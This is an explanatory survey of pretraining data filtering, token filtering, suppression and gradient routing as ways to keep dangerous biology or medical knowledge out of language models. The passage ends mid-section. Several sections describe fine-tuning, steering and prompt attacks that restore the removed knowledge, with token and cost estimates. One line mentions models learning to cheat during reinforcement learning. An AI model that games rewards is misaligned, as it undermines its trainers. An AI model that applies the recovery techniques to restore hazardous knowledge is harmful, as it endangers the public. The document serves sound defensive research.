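Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report Anthropic's attempt to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they generated them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. A version that does not refuse requests wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

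The researchers then compared several kinds of classifier on these documents. The cheapest to run searched for names from a list of sensitive items, and another used the frequency of words and word pairs. A third used two language models, one specialised in weapons text, and flagged any document that the specialised model predicted much better than the ordinary one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a set of written rules, had the highest F1 score, 0.96. A much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples came second with 0.94. Running Sonnet over an entire corpus would have been too expensive, so the researchers used the small model instead. They read samples of what it flagged and found the kind of text they wanted to remove.

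Chen and colleagues then tested the filters directly by pretraining pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. When they added a prompted classifier as a second filtering step, the filter became useless: the filtered model did slightly better on the weapons questions than the unfiltered one, even though this type of classifier had ranked first on the synthetic documents. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from tidy answers written by a model, and that a few rules in a prompt cannot capture what counts as harmful. Adding the list of names to the small model made no consistent difference, and they settled on filtering with the small model alone.

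With that filter, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25 per cent, and Chen and colleagues measure the reduction against that baseline:

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 33\%$$

The arithmetic is correct, but the absolute change is small. In a test of 1,000 questions, the filtered model would answer 29 fewer correctly. Assuming the models guess whenever they can't answer a question, the unfiltered one could answer about 12 per cent of the questions without guessing and the filtered one about 8 per cent. Because the unfiltered model could answer so few, the result is a poor guide to how much filtering would lower a much stronger model's score. The published margins are ±0.4 points. If these are standard errors, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere between 22 and 44 per cent.

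At this threshold, scores did not drop significantly on the other tests, which covered prose, code, mathematics, MMLU as a whole and its chemistry and biology questions. Mathematics scores were noisy, rising at some thresholds and falling at others. The chemistry and biology result matters most, because an overly aggressive filter mainly lowered those scores. But Chen and colleagues tried several thresholds and highlight one, judged on the same tests they report, which may make it look better than it is. They also kept the two corpora the same size by drawing replacements from a larger pool, which a developer already using all the available text could not do.

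Casper and colleagues cite a study in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models. They suggest that implementation details matter a lot, and note that developers often do not publish how much text they removed or how much compute they used to do so.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document about gardening may contain two sentences on an unwanted subject, such as treating snake bites. A document filter has to either keep those sentences or discard the whole document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) remove only the tokens that belong to the unwanted subject, partly because models can learn from small fragments of text. GPT-2, for example, picked up basic French from phrases quoted in English documents.

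Their models were too small to show any ability with weapons, so they used medicine as a proxy domain and biology as the neighbouring subject to preserve. Medicine here includes symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology, but not psychiatry, public health or non-medical genetics. They tried two methods. Loss masking changes the pretraining loss to

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

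where m is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The model still reads the medical tokens but gets no practice in predicting them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. This makes the surrounding text less coherent.

Labelling single tokens is harder than labelling documents. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features people can often interpret, to find 600 medical features in an existing Google model. They labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They also labelled neighbouring tokens with weaker activity, so that the label would cover all of "insert the catheter", not only "catheter". They then trained a 224-million-parameter classifier on these labels. It reads text in both directions because the words that show whether "virus"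 means a disease or software may come later.

Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18 per cent of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical, so a document filter would also have discarded the harmless half. The classifier also missed medical text, since more than a tenth of the tokens were medical in 37 per cent of all documents. When Rathi and Radford trained models of 521 million parameters with a range of filtering thresholds, token filtering reduced performance on biology less than document filtering did for the same reduction in performance on medicine.

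### The effect of model size

Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown. The slowdown is the compute a filtered model needs to reach a given loss on medical text, divided by the compute an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss. It grew with model size, and for the largest models it was about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token removal.

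The second figure, a 7,000-fold slowdown, is less dramatic than it sounds. The researchers increased the training data in proportion to model size, so compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. The slowdown therefore means that the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicts medical text about as well as an ordinary model with about 22 million parameters. That is smaller than any model in the comparison, so the exact figure probably depends on extrapolating beyond the measurements. Extra compute also reduces a large model's loss so little that a modest difference in loss corresponds to an enormous difference in compute.

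The other tests are easier to interpret. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores but didn't affect their scores in other subjects. It reduced the correctness of free-form answers to patients' questions by a factor of 10 to 20, depending on which of the paper's two figures one uses. One model attributed botulism, a form of food poisoning, to bullying and social media. Document filtering harmed these answers less.

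Starting the filter 40 per cent of the way through training made it about ten times less effective, and even a few extra labelling errors weakened it considerably. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold to remove more text, since a large enough model can still learn the wanted subjects from what remains. But this also raised the loss on everything else.

Rathi and Radford found that token removal made it easier to train models to refuse questions about the removed subject. After training to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered models did so about twice as often as the ordinary model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. Removing toxic text seems to make refusal harder. Rathi and Radford explain the difference by arguing that their models only have to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones, whereas toxic text is mostly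 made of familiar words. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The token-filtered models were poor at telling one removed subject from another, such as neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily teach them to refuse one and discuss the other.

Two later studies also found that the effect grows with size. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters on general text and virology, leaving out cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. As size increased, the filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones on the missing subjects but stayed close to them on the rest. They suggest that small models mostly learn how language works in general, which they can learn from any text, while larger models also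 learn the details of a subject, which requires text about it.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of words. The models had 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In a test of predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, scaling from the smallest size to the largest improved the filtered models only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones, with a margin of error from 13 to 60 per cent. On other proteins, the filtered models improved 99 per cent as much. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences undid the filter for less than $80, even in the largest model.

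Much of this effect came from one family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models modeled best. Removing more data had diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but increased the loss on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much.

Nobody has published such a comparison near the size of a frontier model, and both later studies trained their largest models only once. The trend could reverse because, as Rathi and Radford point out, a very capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses or from examples it finds with a search tool. Missed text is already a problem in smaller models. When Roland and colleagues left half of the training data unlabelled, a filtered model with 800 million parameters did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model that had completed 85 per cent of its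 training.

### The cost to general ability

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) gave an early warning in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* that filtering can make models perform worse. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on a web corpus after applying either a toxicity filter or a quality filter, which keeps text that resembles books and Wikipedia. The table shows the change in average score on a large collection of question-answering tests.

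| Filter | Text kept | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, loose | 91% | +2.5% |
| Quality, medium | 73% | +1.2% |
| Quality, strict | 46% | +0.7% |
| Toxicity, loose | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity, medium | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity, strict | 61% | −2.7% |

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the toxicity filters may have done harm by leaving less text to train on. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the medium quality filter removed slightly more text than the medium toxicity filter and still improved the score. A likelier cause is that toxic documents were better written on average than non-toxic ones. Books, for example, scored high on both toxicity and quality. The toxicity filters made models produce less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising it. The quality filters had the opposite effects.

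*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) casts doubt on quality filters too. It compares a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, with five filtered versions of that sample. A model with 15 million parameters did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample, however long it trained. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample if they went through the data enough times. Large models even benefited from extra documents whose words had been randomly shuffled, perhaps because words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

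For now this has little effect on developers who use the whole web. The larger the sample, the more training it took for the unfiltered version to do better. Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for an archive of 240 trillion tokens, this would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times the compute of the largest training run they cite. The estimate is a long extrapolation from samples of at most 10 billion tokens.

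The result bears only partly on safety filters. The five filters kept between 2 and 50 per cent of the text, so the models trained on their output had much less to learn from. A filter for weapons text can be far narrower. Even the broadest filter in the protein study removed only about 5 per cent of the sequences. A safety filter is also meant to make the model worse at one subject, whereas Mohri and colleagues measured loss on general text, which would hardly change if one small subject were missing. If large models can learn from shuffled words, they may also learn from fragments of dangerous text that a filter misses, which is a reason for higher recall. The result does apply to false positives, because when text is scarce and compute is plentiful, every harmless document a filter removes is a loss, even a badly written one.

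### Knowledge with legitimate uses

The most serious objection to filtering is that people need much of this knowledge for good purposes. People who defend computer systems, for example, have to know how others attack them. The medical experiment shows what someone with an honest question gets from a model that lacks the subject. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works better on whole fields of science than on very specialised topics, and that its effect on closely connected abilities, such as attack and defence in computer security, is still an open question.

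A narrow filter affects few legitimate users, but a model may infer the missing facts from related material, as happened in the invented medical world of *Beyond Safe Data*, or look them up if it has web access. A broad filter is harder to get around but removes more useful science. Chen and colleagues' results suggest a middle course may be possible, because chemistry and biology scores held up while the weapons score fell. But the tests were multiple-choice, and the model had learned few of the dangerous answers even without filtering. None of these experiments tested whether a working biologist would find the filtered model less useful.

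Rathi and Radford accept that filters are hard to get right for knowledge of this kind, but they still consider filtering safer because post-training safeguards are easy to get around. They also suggest that a developer could give the public a filtered model and give approved users one with the missing knowledge restored. That answers the objection fairly well for a company that runs its models on its own servers, since it can check who its users are. With open weights, anyone who can download the fuller version can also pass it on, so the developer has to make a single decision for everyone about what to filter out.

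## Attack tests of filtered models

Anyone who downloads a filtered model can try to teach it the subject that was removed from its training data. A little fine-tuning can bring back knowledge that safety training has only suppressed, because the weights still contain it. Teaching a model a subject it never learned requires suitable text and computing power. Researchers attack their own models to estimate how much of each an attacker would need, which is a measure of how strong the safeguard is.

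One way to define recovery is to compare the filtered model with an otherwise identical model trained on the full corpus. Let θ_D be the filtered model's weights after fine-tuning on D tokens about the missing subject, θ_ref the weights of the unfiltered model, and L the loss on other text about that subject. The attacker then needs

$$D^* = \min\{D : L(\theta_D) \le L(\theta_{\text{ref}})\}$$

tokens. For a model with N parameters, fine-tuning takes roughly 6ND* arithmetic operations. The attacker has to pay for both the text and the computing, and one may be far more expensive than the other. Some studies use a test score in place of the loss.

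These tests also matter for models that stay on a company's servers. If someone who can change the weights has trouble restoring an ability, a user who can only write prompts is unlikely to draw it out.

### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* reports longer fine-tuning attacks than any of the earlier studies it compares itself with. Kyle O'Brien and Stephen Casper led the project, a collaboration between EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, varying only the training text. They wanted to remove biology that could help someone create a biological threat. For safety, they used a proxy, the biology part of WMDP, which covers related knowledge that is fairly harmless in itself.

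The filter first flagged documents using a blocklist of about 6,000 terms, which another language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific papers on these subjects. The small classifier could then clear flagged documents that were harmless.

In the two filtered models that the researchers studied most, the classifier did less than this design suggests. For pretraining, the filter simply deleted every document with two or more listed terms, 8.4 per cent of the total. The "strong" filter did the same for midtraining and deleted 9.4 per cent of documents. The "weak" filter kept midtraining documents that the classifier judged harmless, so it deleted only 5.0 per cent.

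On WMDP's biology questions, always choosing the longest option gives a score of 46 per cent. The researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format, in which the model is given each answer separately and the software compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. The table shows percentages from EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page that accompanies the released models. Random guessing scores 25 per cent in both biology columns and on MMLU.

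| Model | Threat-related biology, multiple choice | Threat-related biology, separate answers | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.0 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking | 29.5 | 29.1 | 43.6 | 54.1 |
| Unfiltered, stronger circuit breaking | 27.4 | 24.4 | 42.7 | 56.4 |
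| Weak filter, stronger circuit breaking | 30.0 | 23.9 | 43.5 | 58.0 |

Circuit breaking is a post-training safeguard that trains small additions to the network to scramble the model's internal activity when it processes text on the forbidden subject. The stronger version also trains the model against disturbances of that activity that software generates to provoke the unwanted answers.

The filtered models scored close to chance when each answer option was evaluated separately. On multiple-choice questions, the weak filter removed only half of the unfiltered model's advantage over random guessing, and circuit breaking removed more. The remaining advantage could come from shortcuts for answering multiple-choice questions or from general knowledge of biology.

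The weak filter left the MMLU score almost unchanged, while the strong one lowered it by 1.7 points. Nearly all of the weak filter's gain in average score on the general tests comes from LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. This gain is not a real benefit, since midtraining alone lowered the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score from 63 to 47 per cent. EleutherAI also tested school and college biology and describes the effects on its general tests as minor, but it makes its stronger claim, of no apparent net loss, only for subjects other than biology.

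### Fine-tuning the filtered models

For the main attack, the researchers fine-tuned the models on two passes through the 24,453 papers, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. These papers were nearly ideal material for an attacker because the test questions came from the same kind of papers. According to EleutherAI, all the models' scores rose, but the filtered models still scored noticeably lower than the unfiltered one at the end. The models with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered level after only a little fine-tuning. Attackers had undone earlier post-training safeguards within several hundred steps, so filtering lasted more than ten times as long.

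Benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which were not chosen for their biology content, undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' scores. This is strong evidence for the distinction between missing and suppressed knowledge, because unrelated text can disrupt a mechanism that hides facts but is unlikely to supply the facts themselves.

One attack worked surprisingly well. The researchers altered the network's internal vectors, using 32 sample questions to find changes that produced correct answers. This raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions, but not when the answer options were presented separately. The researchers suspect that the changes taught the models a general method for answering multiple-choice questions rather than any biology.

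EleutherAI also attacked versions of SafeLM, the model trained on rewritten and labelled text. These versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. The researchers suggest that the difference depends on what a filter is meant to remove. A model can be rude or willing to help a criminal without any precise information, whereas scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of the documents, so removing those documents can remove the facts. This explanation fits the results but is still a conjecture, because nobody has filtered the same corpus for both purposes and attacked the resulting models in the same way.

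### Facts supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. To test this, EleutherAI had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from abstracts of papers on threat-related biology. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the right abstract. A real search tool would probably help somewhat less, because it wouldn't always find the right page.

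Circuit breaking made up for this weakness. A model with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted giving the correct answer even when the abstract contained it. It also resisted prompts with worked examples and changes to the network's internal vectors better than a model with filtering alone. But every combination of defences failed when the attacker fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract, both of which are easy for an attacker with open weights.

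Combining filtering with circuit breaking lowers benchmark scores slightly in some versions and considerably in others. Adding the stronger form of circuit breaking to the weakly filtered model lowered its MMLU score by 1.3 points, according to EleutherAI. Adding the plain form to the strongly filtered model lowered its MMLU score by 3.8 points and its score on a test of everyday common sense by 7.9.

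The researchers also tried to replace the filtered information with false information by having Claude rewrite the threat-related papers with errors and adding the results to the midtraining data. This made the model slightly slower to learn the real facts later, but often raised its test scores before any attack. EleutherAI suspects that even false text about biology taught the model enough vocabulary to guess better, and that unconnected errors do not form a coherent false belief.

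A filtered model's ability to use supplied facts can be an advantage for a company that keeps its weights private. The company could connect the model to a database of sensitive biology only for approved researchers. EleutherAI suggests this arrangement, which avoids training a second model.

### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

A filter discards dangerous documents, but a developer could also use them as negative examples. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried this with medicine as a proxy domain. They first removed the most medical documents from a corpus of educational web pages, up to 20 per cent of its tokens. They then trained models on the rest, but after every 50 ordinary steps they inserted one suppression step, using documents from the most medical 5 per cent of the corpus. Leaving aside the details of the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, a suppression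 step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{medical}}(\theta)$$

where η is the size of an ordinary training step and c, usually 5, makes this one larger. The gradient ∇L points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. Ordinary training moves the weights the opposite way, so a suppression step makes the model worse at predicting medical text. The 50 steps that follow repair much of the accidental damage to other subjects.

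This procedure, called gradient ascent, resembles the unlikelihood training in Korbak and colleagues' comparison, but the unlikelihood penalty fades as a token's probability approaches zero, while gradient ascent keeps pushing it lower. Glarou and Jaggi tried six alternatives, including one that stopped once a token was less likely than under random guessing. Plain gradient ascent gave the best balance between resistance and general performance.

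An optimiser also keeps running averages of recent gradients. When ordinary and suppression steps shared these averages, suppression looked much stronger at the end of pretraining, but nearly all of the extra effect vanished within the first few steps of an attack. Sharing them also badly damaged the model's performance in biology, the neighbouring subject. The main experiments therefore kept separate averages for the two kinds of step.

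Glarou and Jaggi attacked the finished models by fine-tuning them on medical papers from the PubMed database until the models predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many tokens this took, in millions.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
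| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

The unlearning method pushes a finished model's internal vectors for medical text towards a random direction and is meant to leave its other vectors unchanged. At the largest size, DETER required 20 times as many tokens as document filtering, 14 times as many as later unlearning and nine times as many as token filtering. The last row is not strictly comparable with the others, because Glarou and Jaggi used weaker suppression and stricter token filtering at that size.

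DETER reduced general ability only slightly. At 1.03 billion parameters, its loss on ordinary text was 0.01 higher than the unfiltered model's, while the loss with document filtering alone was 0.02 lower. On biology questions, the loss on the correct answer rose by 0.59 with DETER, 0.44 with document filtering, 1.01 with token filtering and 1.13 with later unlearning. DETER therefore preserved biology better than the two other methods that went beyond document filtering. The suppression steps take extra compute, and their harm to neighbouring subjects depends on the classifier, because the model trains against any harmless document in the medical set.

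Starting suppression later made the models harder to attack but did more damage to their performance on biology. At 521 million parameters, when suppression started 60 per cent of the way through pretraining, recovery took 16 times as many tokens as it did with document filtering, compared with 13.5 times for an earlier start. Loss on biology questions rose by 1.02 instead of 0.70. For larger models, an early start therefore preserves most of the resistance with less damage to biology performance.

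The attacks still used very little compute in absolute terms. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, training on 2.09 million tokens would take less than a minute on a single H100, a widely used AI chip, and cost about four cents. Every defense failed within the attack budget. Glarou and Jaggi also continued the attack on their largest model to about 16 million tokens. By then, DETER had lost its advantage over token filtering on medical questions, although it kept some advantage over document filtering. They pretrained each model only once.

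DETER and *Deep Ignorance* define recovery differently, which probably helps explain why 100,000 tokens undid document filtering in DETER when 305 million did not fully undo it in *Deep Ignorance*. DETER's target was the loss that a model trained on educational web pages gets on medical papers. An attacker can probably get partway there by teaching the style of medical papers, without many of the facts. The target in *Deep Ignorance* was a score on factual questions, which requires more specific knowledge. The ratios within each study are therefore more informative than a comparison of their token counts.

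### Restoring viral knowledge to protein models

In the study of protein models by Maiwald and colleagues, where fine-tuning on the missing sequences undid the filter, the researchers also tried less direct training. They measured the effect with laboratory experiments, or assays, which record how each of many mutations changes a protein. A model predicts which mutations are more damaging, and the researchers compare its ranking with the measured one. For n mutations without ties, the rank correlation is

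$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where dᵢ is the difference between a mutation's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

On 18 held-out viral assays, the filtered 3-billion-parameter model averaged 0.141, which was 0.116 below the unfiltered model. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on measurements from 135 other assays, 13 of them viral. This mixed fine-tuning narrowed the gap to 0.063. To restore the filtered model fully, they first trained it on about 1.3 billion tokens of the viral sequences the filter had withheld. Its average was then 0.025 above the unfiltered model's, and after the same mixed fine-tuning the two were within 0.001.

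Even fine-tuning without any viral assays raised the filtered model's average from 0.141 to 0.214, making up 63 per cent of its original deficit. The unfiltered model improved too, so the gap between them only narrowed from 0.116 to 0.091. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not help at all. The results probably differ because Maiwald and colleagues' harmless data taught the same task they tested, while Wikipedia articles have little to do with questions about dangerous biology. A filter may therefore be weaker against harmless training in a related skill than the Wikipedia test suggests.

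Biological models may also retain more than their output shows. Scale AI, a data company, reports that its joint project with several universities and research groups found that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of such models despite filtering. Fine-tuning could recover it, as could probing, which trains a small classifier on the network's internal activity. One possible reason is that a network can learn much about viral proteins from similar proteins in other organisms.

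The compute needed for recovery rose with model size. For the hardest group of viral sequences, recovery took 0.3 to 0.4 exaFLOPs (billion billion operations) at 150 million parameters, 4.1 to 4.6 at 650 million and 14 to 24 at 3 billion. Maiwald and colleagues think this compute requirement could become a real obstacle for much larger models. But the largest model uses about four times as much compute per token as the next largest, so the last increase is consistent with it needing no more tokens to recover. Larger models improved more with each fine-tuning step, but filtering had also put them further behind.

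### What the price of an attack means

An attack test that recovers some of the filtered knowledge gives an upper limit on the effort needed to recover that much, because someone else may find an easier way. EleutherAI acknowledges that other attacks would probably extract more from its models than its own did. Its researchers use the term "tamper-resistance" rather than "robustness" because they never expected filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data. They hoped it would stop attackers who lack such data.

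The cost of computing power is unlikely to stop anyone. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, though that is the price of the attack EleutherAI ran, which left the models somewhat below the unfiltered level. If cost grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the same attack on a model with a trillion parameters would cost roughly $7,000. This estimate is crude, but even several times that amount would be small for a well-funded group.

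Data may be a greater obstacle. EleutherAI notes that creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and expects that a suitable collection of dangerous text would cost an attacker perhaps tens of thousands of dollars and require expert effort. Truly dangerous material may be harder to collect than the WMDP proxy. But once one group has paid for a collection, others can copy it. Data is hardly an obstacle for protein models, because most of the relevant sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues' estimate excludes the cost of finding them.

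The amount of data needed may also fall as models learn faster. For document filtering in the DETER experiments, it fell from 130,000 tokens to 100,000 as models grew ninefold, although the total compute rose because each token required more. Stronger models might need even less data. DETER's own results showed the opposite trend, with larger models needing more text, but the largest model had only about a billion parameters.

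None of the tests measures how much a model would help a real attacker. WMDP tests factual knowledge, and EleutherAI notes that causing harm may also require other skills, such as interpreting images and using tools. A model with a low score might still help with laboratory planning, while one with a high score might add little to what a person could find in a textbook. Maiwald and colleagues say that no existing benchmark relates their correlations to biological risk. How hard it is to restore a test score is therefore only a rough guide to how hard it is to get useful help.

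O'Brien has since become more doubtful about his own work. In autumn 2026 he wrote that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models and that *Deep Ignorance* may have been too optimistic because it emphasised what filtering can do over how it fails. A footnote in the paper's first version had played down the danger of search tools because a person could use them without the model. O'Brien now thinks this relied too heavily on the chatbots of 2025. He points out that he already knows how to program and still gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments, so a capable assistant can be useful even to someone who has access to the information.

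He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time but stop working as models improve. He wants developers of open models to invest in methods that stop a model from learning a dangerous subject later or reasoning about it when the facts are in the prompt. In EleutherAI's tests, circuit breaking prevented that reasoning, but only until the attacker fine-tuned the model.

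## Removal tests of networks with separable knowledge

A filter has to judge each document before training, and a dangerous document that it misses can teach the whole network. Gradient routing lets the model learn from sensitive text but confines most of that learning to weights that the developer can delete. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method, which has three steps:

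1. The developer labels some of the training text as sensitive and sets aside part of the network for it.
2. The whole network predicts the text as usual. If the text is sensitive, the software then blocks or reduces the updates to weights outside the set-aside part.
3. After training, the developer deletes the set-aside part and may train the model briefly on ordinary text to repair the damage.

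### One block split in two

The numbers in the wide vector inside an MLP block are called hidden units, and a developer can divide them into a general group G and a set-aside group S:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2^G\,\sigma(W_1^G h) + W_2^S\,\sigma(W_1^S h)$$

The W₁ weights produce the wide vector, the W₂ weights shrink it back down, and σ is the nonlinear function. Dropping the second term switches off the set-aside half. The table lists the training rules in Selective Gradient Masking, a later version of the method.

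| Text | Set-aside half during prediction | General weights | Set-aside weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled sensitive | On | Frozen | Change |
| Unlabelled | On | Change | Change |
| Labelled general | Off | Change | No change |

Suppose each group has one unit, the input and all four weights are 1, and σ leaves positive numbers unchanged. Each half outputs 1, for a total of 2. If the correct output for a virology passage is 3, the error is 1, and a training step of size 0.1 adds 0.1 to every weight that is free to change. If the passage is labeled sensitive, only the set-aside weights rise to 1.1, and their half outputs 1.21. If the developer then deletes that half, the general half still outputs 1, as if the model had never seen the passage.

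After many such passages, the set-aside weights approach 1.41. Their half then outputs 2, the total is 3 and the error is gone. If the developer fails to label the next virology passage, all four weights can change, but none does because there is no error left to correct. A filtered model has no set-aside half, so it outputs only 1 and the error is 2. The same missed passage raises both of its general weights to 1.2.

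Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. In a real network some error always remains, so the general weights still learn a little from unlabelled text. In one experiment, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single position in a model's internal vectors. Related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same position without being routed. The effect disappeared in a design where labelled and unlabelled text used separate parts of the network. This fits the explanation, because the set-aside part never helped to predict unlabelled text in that design.

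The first removal test used a model with 28 million parameters and a corpus of children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. When some of these forest stories were unlabeled, routing removed more of the model's ability to predict forest stories than filtering did, even after the model was retrained on 64 forest stories. When every story had its label, filtering was the hardest to undo. Routing also made the model worse at predicting the other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of text routed.

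In a larger but cruder test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "PCR". Deleting the set-aside part raised the loss more on ordinary text (by 1.94) than on virology (by 1.69). They then repaired the model with a little ordinary text and retrained it on two virology documents. The loss was then still 0.18 above its original level on virology, but only 0.03 above it on ordinary text. Leaving the 20 tokens out of the measurement hardly changed the result, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those tokens.

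*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the idea to propensities. The method routes the cheating a model learns during reinforcement learning into weights that a developer can delete.

### Selective Gradient Masking

The original method stops the error signal at the general hidden units. In the example above, this keeps sensitive text from changing the general W₁ weights, but the text still changes the general W₂ weights, and earlier layers receive an altered signal. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which computes all the gradients from sensitive text normally and then sets those for the general weights to zero in every layer.

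The main test of SGTM used a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel, and SGTM set aside one of the 32 heads in each layer, along with 64 of the 4,096 MLP units. A weak filter removed only articles that Wikipedia's own classifier labelled as biology, and a strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much of a full training run an ordinary model would need to match each model's loss.

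| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | About 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | About 5% | 33% | 115% |
| SGTM | 1% | 62% | 95% |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge and preserved far more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. Shilov and colleagues conclude that SGTM offers a better trade-off than either filter, because its loss on biology was higher at any given loss on the retained subjects. But the finished model with the weak filter was better at everything else, including medicine and chemistry, so a developer who could tolerate slightly more biology knowledge might prefer it.

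SGTM's compute penalty is about 5 per cent compared with ordinary training, though the paper also gives a figure of 6 per cent. The filtered models scored above 100 per cent on other subjects because they had the same amount of training as the ordinary model, with more text on those subjects in place of the text that was filtered out. SGTM's penalty is therefore closer to 14 per cent when compared with the weak filter.

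To measure its tolerance of labelling errors, the researchers trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, removed the Spanish, and deliberately left some Spanish stories unlabelled. They define leakage as

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in training}}$$

A filter has a leakage of 1 because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. When a fifth of the Spanish (144 million tokens) was unlabelled, a 64-million-parameter SGTM model learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of 0.007. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging because larger models may otherwise need more accurate filters, but the largest of these models is very small by current standards. With perfect labels, filtering removed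 Spanish as well as SGTM did and harmed English less.

The Spanish stories with missing labels were also chosen at random. A real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text, such as an unusual dialect or a dangerous idea expressed in innocent words. The set-aside part of the network may not have learned enough from labelled text to absorb these.

In a fine-tuning attack on the Wikipedia models, SGTM and the strict filter each took 350 steps to return to an ordinary model's loss on biology, and the weak filter took 325. The 350 steps used 92 million tokens of biology, about two thirds as many as the original corpus contained. RMU, a random-direction unlearning method like the one Glarou and Jaggi tested, took only 50 steps. SGTM is therefore about as hard to undo as a filter.

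SGTM also produces two models from one run, one with the set-aside part and one without it. A developer could offer the complete version to approved researchers, but in the main test it was only as good at biology as an ordinary model 15 per cent of the way through training. Letting biology text update more of the shared weights raised this figure to 70 per cent but made removal less thorough, leaving 12 per cent after deletion instead of 1 per cent.

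### A module for each subject

Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules, or GRAM, makes this kind of access control its main purpose. Roland and colleagues, who work mostly at the company AE Studio, add several small modules to each MLP layer, one for every sensitive subject:

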